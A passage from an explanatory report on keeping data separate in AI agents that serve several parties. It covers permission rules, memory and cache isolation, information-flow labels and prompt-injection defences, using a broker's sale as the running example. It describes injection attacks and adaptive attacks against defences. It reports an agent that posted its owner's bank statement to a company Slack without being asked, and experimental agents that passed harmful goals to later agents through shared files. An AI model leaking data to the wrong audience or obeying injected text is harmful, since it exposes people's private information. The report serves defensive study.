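Suppose an independent surveyor inspects the machine and sends the agent a report. The broker has set these permissions:

| Action | Seller | Buyer | Surveyor |
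|---|---|---|---|
| Book an inspection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change the asking price | Yes | No | No |
| Submit an offer | No | Yes | No |

If the seller asks the agent to lower the asking price and the agent has read nothing else, *X* contains only the seller, and the agent may change the price. If the agent has also read a message from the buyer, *X* contains both, and the only action that both may perform is booking an inspection, so the software blocks the price change. It doesn't need to determine whether the buyer's message contained planted instructions, because the buyer has no right to change the seller's price.

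The rule blocks legitimate work in the same way. Suppose the seller asks the agent to read the surveyor's report and reduce the price by the cost of the repairs it lists. The surveyor isn't allowed to change prices, so the agent can't lower the price, even though the seller asked it to.

Adding a person to *X* can only reduce what the agent is allowed to do, so the order in which the agent reads things matters. If the seller wants a price change that doesn't depend on the report, the agent can make the change before reading it. If the new price does depend on the report, changing the order won't help, but the seller can read the report, decide on a price and type it in a new session. The record would then name only the seller, which is fair if the seller made the decision but misleading if the seller merely pasted in the surveyor's text.

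The rule resembles one Kenneth Biba proposed in the 1970s, under which a program becomes less trusted when it reads less trustworthy data. Biba's rule gives the program a single level of trust, whereas Conflux keeps the list of names, so the buyer's message can block a price change without blocking an offer on the buyer's behalf.

### What the Conflux theorem guarantees

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action covered by the rule will run if anyone who influenced it lacked permission for it. The proof makes five assumptions:

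1. Every such action passes through the check. It runs only if the permission rule allows it and the separate checks on reading, visibility, consent and arguments do too.
2. The system correctly records who supplied every input that influenced the model's proposal or the action, including inputs that affected only the choice of tool, recipient or next step. Copying text into a new document doesn't remove its original author from the record.
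3. The software really does apply the rule as stated.
4. The action that runs is the one that the software checked, and nobody can change the permissions between the final check and the action.
5. The list of people who influenced the action is known and contains at least one person.

The proof goes through the run one event at a time. The second assumption ensures that the list includes everyone who influenced the action. The first and third ensure that everyone on the list had permission when the software checked, and the fourth ensures that they still had it when the action ran. The proof does not depend on how the model behaves.

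Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge that the assumption of accurate records is the hardest to satisfy. An ordinary drive might list the last person to edit a document but not the person whose email the editor copied into it.

The theorem is also limited to actions that change something outside the agent. It doesn't cover reading a file or sending a message, so it doesn't guarantee that the seller can't obtain the buyer's board minutes. Conflux checks reading and disclosure separately, but has no comparable proof about those checks. Each permission also covers a whole kind of action. If the buyer and the seller may both book inspections, text from the buyer could make the agent book one for three in the morning, and the permission rule would allow it.

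The amount of work the rule blocks depends on how precisely the system records authorship. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt tested three kinds of record on 351 artificial cases. In 208, the task could be completed without breaking the rule. In another 48, an agent that checked only the requester's permissions would break the rule.

| Whose permissions the software checks | Achievable tasks completed | Unsafe cases allowed |
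|---|---|---|
| The requester's only | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the material | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Confirmed contributors only | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

When the system knew only who might have written something, it listed an average of 8.6 people per case and wrongly blocked 35 achievable tasks, about 17%. When it knew the actual contributors, it listed an average of 3.1 people and wrongly blocked no tasks.

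That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because a task counts as wrongly blocked only if it could have been done within the rule. The seller's request to reduce the price by the repair costs would presumably count as correctly blocked, although the seller would see it as a failure. The broker could give the surveyor permission to change the price, but then the surveyor could also change it for other reasons. Conflux's design includes limited delegation, which might solve this, but the working version doesn't support it yet.

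There is little evidence about how Conflux performs in practice. The 351 cases are symbolic and involve no language model. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also ran Conflux on AgentDojo, a set of prompt injection tests for agents, but the agents only read data there, so the rule had no actions to block. Other checks used small mathematical models of the defence. Nobody has yet shown how often the rule would stop an agent from doing useful work in a real company.

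### When the existing permissions are wrong

Companies often set users' permissions badly, which weakens every design that relies on them. An agent that can open only what the user can open will still find a redundancy plan that someone shared with the whole company by mistake.

Reports about Microsoft 365 Copilot brought this concern wide attention in 2026. People Matters, summarising an article in Fortune, describes a fictional TikTok sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her performance goals and learns from a confidential document that she may lose her job. Microsoft says Copilot uses only data the user already has permission to view, but old sharing settings, public links and overly broad groups can give people more access than anyone intended.

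Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told Fortune that his company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had it. Zenity sells protection against such problems, and the account in People Matters gives no numbers and names no affected company. His explanation is still plausible. Companies have relied on the effort of searching to deter curious employees, and an agent removes that effort because it can search thousands of files for them. A file shared too widely, which would have gone unnoticed for years, may now appear in an answer to someone who wasn't looking for it.

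Microsoft has also acknowledged a different kind of fault, which it says it has fixed. According to People Matters, Copilot could summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite data protection policies that should have prevented it. The policies were suitable, but the software around the model failed to apply them in those two folders. Conflux's first assumption, that everything passes through the check, can fail in the same way.

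Neither problem is a reason to go back to a service account. If a badly shared folder is open to 200 people, an agent that uses each person's own permissions can reveal it to those 200, while one that uses a service account with access to the folder can reveal it to everyone who can talk to the agent. The second agent can also reveal every correctly protected file that the account can open.

But these problems show that the user's permissions shouldn't be the only limit. An operator can give the agent a list of reviewed folders and let it open a file only if the file is in one of those folders and the user has access to it. Bargury doubts that companies can keep all sensitive data out of an agent's reach, and recommends that they also watch for unexpected access and respond quickly. Monitoring can reveal a badly shared folder before many people have found it, but it can't undo the disclosure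 if the seller has already seen the buyer's limit. The broker can check every permission by hand because there are only two stores. A large company with years of shared folders could start by letting the agent search only a few of them.

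## Isolation of contexts, memory and running environments

Permissions determine what the agent may open, but not what happens to the information afterwards. A limit that the agent was allowed to read in the seller's session can remain in the conversation, a saved note, a cache or a temporary file, and the buyer's next session might use any of these.

Isolation keeps one party's data out of the context, memory and running environment that serve another. An operator has to check every layer, because separate chats don't help much if they write to the same memory.

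| Layer | How data crosses between users | Separation that stops it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation context | One prompt contains several users' messages and files | A separate model call for each user, with only the data that user may see | Plans and summaries that all the calls receive |
| Long-term memory | The agent saves a note for one user and retrieves it for another | A private store for each user | Private notes that the system wrongly saves as shared |
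| Document index | A search of everyone's documents returns another user's passage | A separate index, or an ownership check on every search | Wrong ownership labels, and summaries of several owners' data |
| Prompt cache | The server reuses work on another user's identical text, which can affect response times | A separate cache for each customer | Other timing effects of shared hardware |
| Files and containers | A reused environment still holds an earlier user's files | A fresh environment for each session | Faults in the software that separates environments |
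| Credentials | A login left in memory or in a reused environment works for the next user | A proxy that selects the login from the authenticated user's identity | Logins with overly broad permissions |
| Fine-tuned weights | A model trained on one user's data repeats it to another | No training on private data, or separate weights for each user | Traces of data that are hard to remove after training |

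### Separate model calls

The most direct way to isolate two users' contexts is to call the model separately for each user. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) includes a small test of this with two robots, Alice and Bob. Normally, the model receives both robots' observations in a single call and chooses actions for both. When the researchers injected an instruction into Alice's observations, it also affected Bob's actions in 60% of runs. With a separate call for each robot, that figure fell to 0%.

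Each mode had only five runs, and contamination occurred in three of the shared-mode runs and none of the others. If the number of calls made no difference, all three contaminated runs would still fall in the shared mode about one time in twelve. Chance is a less likely explanation because Bob's contamination rate with shared calls was 100% in an earlier phase of the study.

Separate calls stopped the instruction from spreading, but they didn't make either robot better at resisting an instruction in its own observations. The robots still shared a task description, a memory and a planner, any of which could carry text from one to the other in a longer test.

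### The four modules of Harness-MU

Harness-MU, the software that Fan and colleagues put around four models, uses separate calls for human users. It has four modules, which run in this order:

1. Permission record. Before any model runs, ordinary software called the Gatekeeper records each user's authority level and the protected strings that the user may receive. It takes these from the operator's policy, so a user can't change them by making a claim in the chat.
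2. Plan. The Mediator, which is a model call, writes short guidance for each user, such as to grant the request or to refuse it and offer other help. It receives each user's authorisation as a fixed fact, and its instructions forbid it to include the protected value in the plan.
3. One worker per user. A separate model call writes the reply to each user. It receives that user's request, the shared context and the guidance, but not the other users' conversations. These calls run in parallel.
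4. Output check. Ordinary software called the ComplianceChecker searches each reply for protected strings that the user may not receive. If it finds one, it replaces the whole reply with a fixed refusal.

Fan and colleagues tested this on the access-control task of Muses-Bench. The table gives their scores on a scale from 0 to 1. "One context" means a single model call handles everyone.

| Model | Privacy, one context | Privacy, workers before the output check | Privacy, full Harness-MU | Utility, one context | Utility, full Harness-MU |
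|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.926 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 0.597 | 0.989 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.715 | 0.992 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.940 | 0.939 | 1.000 | 0.697 | 0.991 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.257 | 0.589 |

The full system had no measured leaks with any model, and utility rose by 0.28 to 0.39. GPT-4.1 nano still failed about two in five authorised users.

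Separate workers made almost no difference to privacy until the output check ran. DeepSeek's score rose by 0.006, and the other three fell slightly. A worker can't reveal a value that it never receives, so some of the workers serving unauthorised users probably had the protected value in their context. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that Harness-MU copies parts of the resource context into several workers' prompts, and they suggest leaving out irrelevant fields to save tokens. The Gatekeeper's record already lists who may receive the value, so the software could leave it out of everyone else's prompt, which would protect it much better than searching for it afterwards.

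The higher utility probably comes from the second and third modules. Each worker answers one person and starts with a decision on whether to grant the request, so it doesn't need to work out who is who in a mixed conversation. The experiment doesn't distinguish the effect of the guidance from that of the separate contexts.

### Whether the boundaries are "unbreakable"

Fan and colleagues write that Harness-MU guarantees "unbreakable permission boundaries". Its perfect privacy scores are weak evidence for this, because the output check removes the same strings that the benchmark counts as leaks. The check also never lowered utility, because it blocks only strings that a user may not receive and the utility score counts only authorised users.

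Fan and colleagues defend the list as a register of protected resources, like the access-controlled fields of a database, set before the model writes anything. This is fair, since a real operator would also know many of its secrets in advance. The broker could list "90,000" and other ways of writing the seller's limit, but not every hint at it. Fan and colleagues accept that disguised wording and side channels can get past the check, and they suggest tracking information flow as a future improvement.

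The check can also reveal what it is meant to hide. Suppose the agent discusses prices freely with the buyer and gives the fixed refusal only when a draft reply contains the seller's limit. A buyer who notices which number triggers the refusal has learned the limit. The wording of the refusal also conflicts with the Mediator's instructions. It tells users that they don't appear to be on the authorised list for the resource, but the instructions give mentioning the list of authorised users as an example of a bad refusal, because it reveals the list.

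Checking only the final reply also misses what the system's components pass to each other. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) tested five models in 1,000 multi-agent scenarios. Auditing only the final outputs missed 41.7% of the privacy violations. Internal messages matter to users when a product displays them, as Claude Tag does in the session record that everyone in a channel can open.

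Harness-MU's boundary is therefore unbreakable only in a narrow sense. If the permission record is correct and every reply passes through the check, it reliably keeps listed strings out of final replies to users who aren't allowed to see them. But the seller needs the information itself protected, however the agent words it.

### Contamination without an attacker

One user can unintentionally affect another user's results through shared memory. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, wrote 34 harmless conventions that one user might give an agent. In one example, a hospital user explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent saves this. Another user later asks how many patients there were last year, meaning the calendar year, and the agent answers 2 instead of the correct 0.

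To measure such effects, the researchers ran each later task with and without the earlier user's interaction in memory, which is the comparison that noninterference requires. They tested GPT-4o, an old model, with two hospital databases and a simulated Slack workspace.

| Shared memory | Later tasks with a changed result | Changed results after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III hospital database | 60% | 41% |
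| eICU hospital database | 71% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

The cleaning step was another model call, which rewrote each interaction before the agent saved it. It kept the facts and removed personal preferences and local definitions. If it couldn't separate them, the agent saved nothing. This worked well in the Slack workspace, where the memory consisted of conversation. The hospital agent also saved the program code that had answered each question. Cleaning removed the sentence that defined "last year" but left the code that applied the definition, and the agent copied that code for the next user.

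Users often had no way to notice the failures. Before cleaning, 98% of the failures with the eICU database were wrong answers rather than missing ones. With MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated structure, 41% of the failures produced no answer, so the user could see that something had gone wrong.

An operator can't infer from these rates how often contamination would happen in an ordinary office, because Yang, Li and colleagues deliberately paired each convention with related tasks and used only tasks that the agent could solve without contamination. They measured errors rather than disclosed secrets, but a secret could pass from one user to another in the same way. Suppose the buyer tells the agent to treat any price above 120 as out of range, and the agent saves this as a general rule. If the seller then proposes 121 and the agent calls the price out of range, the seller has learned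 something about the buyer's limit.

### Searching a pooled store

An agent usually finds its notes and documents by searching for similar meaning. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, does the same with the question, and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Closeness doesn't depend on who owns a passage, so if both sides' papers are in one index, the buyer's question about the lowest price for the machine may return the seller's note about that price.

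Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, describe a study called MemLeak that traced disclosures between users to this kind of pooled search. The study used invented users and found that any of three changes could block the leak:

- Partition the store, so that the buyer's search runs only over the buyer's entries.
- Filter the search by ownership labels.
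- Check who owns each result after the search and before the model receives it.

Each change satisfies the same rule. If *q* is the question, *p* the person asking and *M* the memory, everything that the search returns must be in the set

{*m* in *M* : *p* is among the people allowed to read *m*}

The three changes can fail in different ways, however. Partitioning fails if the search goes to the wrong store, and a filter fails if the labels are wrong or a programmer forgets to apply it somewhere. A check after the search can make the results worse. If four of the five closest passages are the seller's, the buyer's session receives only one, even though the buyer's own store may contain four more that are useful.

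*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in systems that use MCP, warns that a customer could craft a query to come close to another customer's data. It cites Amazon guidance that recommends separate indexes or filters for each customer.

Checking who owns each entry isn't enough to decide whether to release text derived from several of them. If the agent saves a note that the buyer's and seller's limits are 30 apart, a buyer whose limit is 120 can calculate the seller's. Lin and colleagues therefore call for a separate check before a summary is released, which takes account of every entry used to write it.

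### Private and shared memory with changing rights

Colleagues would lose much of the benefit of a shared agent if it kept all their notes separate. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing memory into private memory, which only the user who produced it can see, and shared memory, which others can use if their permissions allow it. Each saved fragment has a permanent record of who contributed it, when, which agents helped create it and which resources they used.

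Permissions can change over time, so the system keeps two current lists. One records which agents each user may use, and the other records which resources each agent may read. When agent *a* serves user *u* at time *t*, the fragments potentially available are

{*m* : Agents(*m*) ⊆ Agents(*u*, *t*) and Resources(*m*) ⊆ Resources(*a*, *t*)}

A memory fragment can be used only if the user currently has access to every agent that helped create it and the agent currently has access to every resource it draws on. Suppose an agent reads a project database for one engineer and saves a shared note about it. A colleague can benefit from the note as long as the agent may read that database. If the operator withdraws that access, the note is no longer available, even though nobody has deleted it.

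The formula gives less protection to information that users tell the agent. If the seller types the limit into the chat, the agent uses no outside resource, so Resources(*m*) is empty and the resource condition is always met. The other condition is also met, because the buyer is allowed to use the same agent. The limit then stays hidden from the buyer only if the system has put the fragment in the private tier. Rezazadeh and colleagues claim provable adherence to the access policies, but a system can follow its policy and still expose a fragment that belonged in the private tier.

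A language model may choose the tier. *AIM* (2026), a later design for shared memory, combines automatic privacy classification with access checks in the index. The index can only enforce the label a note has, so if the classifier wrongly labels the seller's limit as shared, a correctly working index will give it to the buyer. The broker could avoid this risk by making every note private unless a person approves sharing it.

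Tests of shared memory suggest that it is hard for an agent to do three things at once: help authorised users, respect access limits and forget what users have asked it to delete. *GateMem* (2026) tests all three with 2,218 hidden checks in 91 long conversations among several parties. It reports a consistent tension among these goals across the models and memory designs it tried. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), which tests memory shared between users, warns that the low leakage it measured doesn't justify using such a memory without access control.

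Users can also regain rights they have lost. Lin and colleagues propose testing an agent with three versions of the same history, in which a colleague keeps access to a project, loses it, or loses and then regains it. A system that deletes notes when someone leaves might pass the version in which the colleague loses access but fail when the colleague returns.

Deleting one party's data from a shared memory can destroy much more than that party contributed. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that records everything the model could see when it wrote each note. Deleting a source makes every note that depended on it unreadable. When the model summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the notes, and a score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the notes,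 and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. The test used only ten conversations and one small model, but the difference is large. An operator who expects to remove a client's data later should probably have the agent write short notes from few sources.

### Caches that several customers share

A cache stores the results of earlier work so that a computer needn't repeat it. When a language model processes a prompt, it calculates sets of numbers called keys and values for each token. Many servers save these in a key-value cache and reuse them when another request begins with the same text, so the second request needs less computation and is usually faster.

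The time saved by caching can reveal information to the other customer, even though they don't receive the cached text. If a request finishes unusually quickly, someone else has probably sent the same opening text recently. *Systematization of Knowledge* describes a 2025 study, *I Know What You Asked*, which found that prompts can leak through key-value caches shared between customers. No file or message has to pass between them, and the software may be working as its designers intended. Lampson called this kind of effect a covert channel.

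The server can close this channel by tagging each cache entry with the customer's identity and reusing it only for that customer, but it then has to process identical text again for each customer. An operator could avoid some of this repeated work by sharing the cached system prompt, if it contains nothing private, and keeping everything after it separate. Even then, customers on the same hardware may be able to tell how busy it is.

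Lin and colleagues cite a study in which a model could make different decisions depending on whether its cached state was reused or recalculated from the same text, because the reused state carried information from the context that had produced it. Clearing a visible conversation might therefore not remove all of its information if the system reuses cached state from it.

Caches of tool results can leak data much more directly. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), an engineering blog post, describes a tool that saves the answer to a slow database query and labels it with the query but not with the person who asked. When someone else makes the same query, the tool returns the first person's answer. The database would have denied the second person access, but the query never reaches it. In the broker's case, both sides might ask for "my latest documents", and the buyer could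 receive the seller's list. Adding the authenticated user to the label prevents this.

### Files, containers and logins

Agents that run code or edit files usually do so in a container, an environment with its own files and processes on a machine that may run many others. Starting a new container takes time, so an operator may keep a pool of them and reuse each one. If the software doesn't clear a container properly, the next user's code may have access to the previous user's temporary files or settings. Those settings can include login credentials, which would let one user act under another's account.

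The safest simple arrangement is to create a new container for each session and destroy it afterwards, with no folder that different parties' sessions can write to. Claude Tag uses a separate sandbox for each thread and keeps credentials outside it, so a file left in the sandbox shouldn't contain a working login. But people using the same thread share its sandbox.

Even when agents' memory is restricted, information can pass between them through shared files. Lin and colleagues describe experiments with agents that researchers had deliberately given harmful goals. When the researchers turned off the agents' memory feature, some agents passed those goals on to later agents through shared files. If an operator gives the buyer's and seller's agents separate memories but one working folder, the seller's limit could reach the buyer's agent in a similar way.

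Separate containers don't guarantee complete isolation either. In September 2026, the security company Check Point reported a channel between ChatGPT containers that belonged to different accounts. The channel is now closed. Most operators rent their containers from a provider and can't inspect the software that separates them, so they depend on the provider to find and fix such faults. They can pay more for separate machines to protect especially valuable secrets.

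### Fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on an operator's own examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A broker might fine-tune a model on clients' past negotiations to improve its advice. Everyone who uses that model then shares weights shaped partly by each client's data, even if their contexts, memories and containers are separate.

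Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. Fan and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on sensitive data greatly increased both memorisation and the amount that others could extract. One possible defence is differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record. However, they also cite evidence that when the fine-tuning data resembles the model's original training data, an outsider may still be able to tell whether a particular record was in the training set.

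Weights also have no equivalent of a file permission. An operator can remove the seller's file from the buyer's search results, but can't isolate what a model learned from the file and hide it from the buyer. The reliable way to keep private data out of shared weights is to avoid training on it. If training is worth the risk, the operator can train a separate set of weights for each party, or keep changing facts in a document store, where ordinary permissions apply.

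### What isolation costs

Separate contexts require more computation. In the access-control test with DeepSeek, Harness-MU made about 50 model calls per scenario, compared with about six for the single agent, and used 151,600 tokens instead of 29,800. It was still slightly faster, at 131 seconds instead of 148, because its workers ran in parallel and each processed a shorter context. The extra computation would therefore mainly increase the operator's bill. Separate caches, indexes and containers also add to that bill.

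Isolating unrelated customers mainly requires extra computation, since one customer's agent rarely needs information from another customer's conversations. Colleagues lose more from isolation. If an engineer teaches the agent how to fix a recurring fault, a fully isolated agent can't use that lesson when someone else meets the same fault. An operator can recover some of this benefit by putting reviewed material, such as manuals and approved solutions, in a shared store that users can read but not write to. Someone has to review the material, and informal knowledge that nobody submits will stay private, though the errors in *No Attacker Needed* show that sharing such knowledge doesn't always help.

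Isolation creates a problem for the broker that more computing power cannot solve. An isolated agent for the buyer and another for the seller can each give good advice and exchange offers through the common channel. But neither can tell its client whether a deal is possible, because that depends on whether the buyer's maximum of 120 is at least as high as the seller's minimum of 90. If both sides bargain too hard, they may walk away from a sale that would have suited them both. To prevent that, some person or program has to receive information from both sides and tell them no more than they have agreed to learn.

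## Controlled disclosure when the parties' information must meet

Suppose the broker adds a small program that receives both limits, the seller's 90 and the buyer's 120, and announces the midpoint, 105, as a fair price. The program works correctly, no attacker can reach it, and it never shows either limit to anyone. But the seller knows one of the two inputs and can work out the other:

2 × 105 − 90 = 120

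The buyer can find the seller's limit in the same way. Announcing the midpoint would reveal just as much if a human broker did it, or if a cryptographic protocol calculated it without any single computer holding both limits. Some results reveal their inputs no matter how they are computed. The broker therefore has to decide what to announce before deciding how to protect the calculation.

### One sealed answer or many

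The broker could announce only whether a deal is possible. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer's limit is a whole number of thousands from 87 to 150, which leaves 64 possibilities. If the seller submits 90 and the answer is yes, the buyer's limit is at least 90, which rules out only 87, 88 and 89. A "no" would have revealed far more, since only those three values would remain, but there would then be no sale to negotiate.

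The protection disappears if the seller can keep submitting new numbers. Each well-chosen number halves the remaining possibilities, so six truthful answers are enough.

| Number the seller submits | Is the buyer's limit at least that high? | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 119 | Yes | 119 to 150 |
| 135 | No | 119 to 134 |
| 127 | No | 119 to 126 |
| 123 | No | 119 to 122 |
| 121 | No | 119 or 120 |
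| 120 | Yes | 120 |

A sealed procedure takes one number from each side, before either has learned anything, and gives one answer. The seller can still lie, for example by submitting 119 to find out whether the buyer would pay that much. But if the buyer's limit were 110, the program would report that no deal is possible, and the seller would lose a sale that suited both sides. This discourages lying only if the broker treats the answer as final, because a seller who gets another round after a "no" loses nothing by lying.

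The broker could also make the midpoint binding. The seller would then learn the buyer's limit only after agreeing to sell at 105, and could use it only in later sales to the same buyer. However, a binding midpoint rewards exaggeration, because a seller who submitted 110 instead of 90 would get 115.

The program reveals less if it rounds the price it announces. If it rounds the midpoint down to a multiple of 10, it announces 100, and the seller can conclude only that the buyer's limit is between 110 and 129. But rounding can spoil a deal. If the seller's limit is 104 and the buyer's is 110, the midpoint is 107 but the program announces 100, which the seller will refuse. The seller can also still find the buyer's exact limit by submitting higher and higher limits. The announced price jumps from 100 to 110 when the seller submits 100, so the buyer's limit must be 2 × 110 − 100 = 120.

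Both methods therefore need a cap on the number of answers. With *k* yes-or-no answers, the seller can distinguish at most 2ᵏ groups of values, so three answers would still leave eight possible limits in this example. The software has to count answers per secret rather than per chat, because otherwise two people from the same company could ask three questions each. If the agent accepts or refuses offers for the buyer strictly according to the buyer's limit, each offer also counts as a question. The buyer can prevent this by deciding on each offer personally, since a refusal might then be a bluff.

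### Labels that stay with the data

Once the broker has decided what each side may learn, the software has to withhold everything else. Information-flow control does this by labelling data and checking the labels wherever data leaves the system. *SPA* (2026), a proposed defence for agents that keep information between requests, distinguishes two uses of these labels. Confidentiality labels keep sensitive data from people who may not receive it, and integrity labels keep untrustworthy data from influencing important actions.

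For confidentiality, each item can have a label that lists its permitted readers:

- the seller's minimum: seller, broker
- the buyer's maximum: buyer, broker
- the service record: seller, buyer, broker

When a program combines two items, only people who may read both may read the result:

Readers(result) = Readers(*a*) ∩ Readers(*b*)

A message may be sent only if every recipient is on its label. The midpoint is calculated from the minimum and the maximum, so only the broker may read it. The check doesn't depend on wording, so the same restriction applies to a remark that an offer is "comfortably high enough" if the agent worked that out from both limits.

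It also blocks the yes-or-no answer the two sides want, because that answer draws on both limits too. Someone has to release it deliberately, which is called declassification. Each side can release information only about its own limit, so both must agree. Shim and colleagues apply this rule in FlowSeal, their defence for personal assistants, where a summary of two protected records can go out only with authorisation for both.

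The agreement should name the exact calculation and how often the program may run it. If the buyer agrees only to "a comparison of the limits", the seller could claim permission for all six questions. *APPA* (2026), another information-flow design for agents, ties each ruling to a single blocked call. The block lifts only when an authority approves the release or a permitted transformation turns the value into one with a different label. Reading more data can't lift it, and a later call needs a fresh approval.

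The comparison program would be such a transformation. It takes two protected numbers and outputs one word that both sides may read. The broker has to trust this program, but it might be only ten lines long, and both sides' engineers could read it before anyone submits a limit.

### A channel with several readers

A common channel has a stricter rule than a private chat, because the agent's reply goes to everyone present:

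Everyone in the channel ⊆ Readers(*m*), for every item *m* that the message draws on

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) defines a violation in terms of who receives a value. A violation occurs when the value reaches someone without the right to hold it, even if other people in the conversation have that right. An agent with the right commits no violation by holding the value.

Suppose the channel contains the seller, the broker, and the buyer's finance director and purchasing clerk. The clerk may not know the company's limit.

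| What the agent's draft draws on | Who may read all of it | Posting in the channel |
|---|---|---|
| The service record | All four | Allowed |
| The buyer's submitted offer of 95 | All four | Allowed |
| The offer and the seller's minimum | Seller, broker | Blocked |
| The buyer's maximum | Director, broker | Blocked, even if the director asked |

It is hard to know what information a draft draws on, because a language model generates text from its whole context and the text doesn't record which items influenced which sentence. The safe assumption is that everything in the context influenced the draft. Under that assumption, if the seller's minimum price is in the agent's context, the software must block even a message about the time of a viewing.

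*Authorization Before Context* (2026) moves the check earlier, before stored information enters the model's context. Software adds an item only if every current viewer belongs to the item's audience. It takes the list of viewers from the channel's own data, and if that data is missing or inconsistent, it adds only public information. The model can then write freely, because everyone present is allowed to see everything in its context.

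*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) applies the same condition for as long as a note is saved. The software sets the note's audience from the conversation where the agent wrote it, keeps that label when the agent rewrites or summarises the note, and widens the audience only by an explicit decision. The agent can therefore use more information than it could with fully separate memories. If everyone agrees on an inspection date in the common channel, the agent can recall it in the buyer's private chat. The agent can't bring what the buyer says privately into the common channel.

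The broker would also have to account for people who join later. A new member who can scroll back through the channel can read messages that the software checked against a smaller group. The software could hide the older messages or check them again.

Audience labels, like author labels, don't guarantee that information is true. *Authorization Before Context* acknowledges that a planted item can still reach everyone in its recorded audience, though it can't enlarge that audience.

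### A bank statement in the company's Slack

A message can reach the wrong audience without an attacker. In 2026, Shane Mac, the chief executive of XMTP Labs, was using two agents from SpaceXAI's Grok Bot service. The one he called "Personal CFO" could read his bank accounts, and the other, "Chief of Staff", had access to his company's Slack. *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement*, an article in Mint by Katherine Bindley of the Wall Street Journal, reports that an employee alerted Mac to a Slack message showing his checking and savings balances, building costs for a house, and regular payments such as his car insurance.

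Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, a German-language report that relies on the technology magazine t3n, adds that other executives could see the figures for about two hours. The finance agent had no access to Slack, but it could communicate with the agent that did. Mac had wanted a monthly summary sent only to him.

The accounts of the cause differ slightly. According to Mint, the agent confused chat groups with similar names, and Mac wrote in a follow-up post that the agent had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". Heute attributes the choice of channel to the finance agent's title, which made an executive channel seem suitable. It also quotes Mac as saying nobody had asked for the agent's post. The agent apologised for choosing the wrong audience, but a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence about the cause. Mac says the Grok Bot team told him it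 had fixed the problem.

Separate permissions didn't prevent this disclosure, because the agent that could read the bank data could send it to the agent that could post in Slack. A label on the data listing Mac as the only permitted reader would have blocked the post in any channel with another member, whichever group the agent had mistaken the channel for. The label would have had to stay attached when the data passed between the agents, and the software would have had to check the channel's actual members instead of its name.

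### How CaMeL and FIDES keep labels on data

Two designs from 2025 keep labels on data while an agent works. In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, a model writes a program and ordinary software runs it:

1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program made up of tool calls.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It attaches to each value a record of where the value came from and who may read it, and it combines these records as the program combines values.
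3. If the program needs a fact from untrusted text, a second model with no tools extracts it. The fact returns to the program as a labelled value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of everything the call would use.

If the seller asks the agent to tell the buyer whether a mechanic has replaced the gearbox, the program reads the service record, has the second model extract the answer, and sends it. The buyer is allowed to read the service record, so the message goes through. Text that someone has planted in the record might produce a wrong answer about the gearbox, but it can't add a step that opens the file containing the seller's minimum.

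Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection succeeded within its threat model. They tested it with o3, which is now an old model. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. An operator also has to rebuild an existing agent to use CaMeL.

The labels don't catch every leak. Suppose a program sends the seller an inspection form only if the buyer's limit is at least 110. The form contains nothing secret, but a seller who knows the rule can infer from receiving it that the limit is at least 110. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated a leak through this kind of indirect dependency in their own system, and another through errors that an attacker can trigger. An interpreter could label every action that depends on a protected condition, but it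 would then block more harmless messages.

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, lets the model plan as it goes. According to *SPA*, it keeps a confidentiality label and an integrity label for the model's current context, and updates both by combining the labels of everything the model has seen. Once the model reads the seller's minimum, the buyer is no longer permitted to read what the model writes next, so even a message to the buyer about parking would fail the check.

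FIDES can reduce this problem by keeping a value hidden in a variable. The model can then call a tool to forward the seller's file without reading the file itself, so the file doesn't affect the context's label. This doesn't help if the model has to read the seller's minimum to advise the seller on an offer. The broker could start a new context for the next message to the buyer, but that context would lack whatever the agent had just worked out.

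Shim and colleagues write that the model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement, whereas Narisetty and colleagues classify FIDES as a deterministic check on tool calls. The second description is more consistent with FIDES's labels, which the software combines by rule. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that the deployed version treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. *Authorization Before Context* defaults to the safer option when its own information is missing.

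### Testing an outside check with an attack designed for it

The AgentDojo figures for CaMeL come from a fixed set of attacks, which an attacker who knows the defence could try to improve on. Narisetty and colleagues included such an attacker in their June 2026 evaluation, but tested only Progent, the software that compares tool calls with privilege rules. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, and ran everything three times. Their adapted attack targeted Progent's weakest part, a language model that writes and updates the rules.

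| Setting | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent, standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
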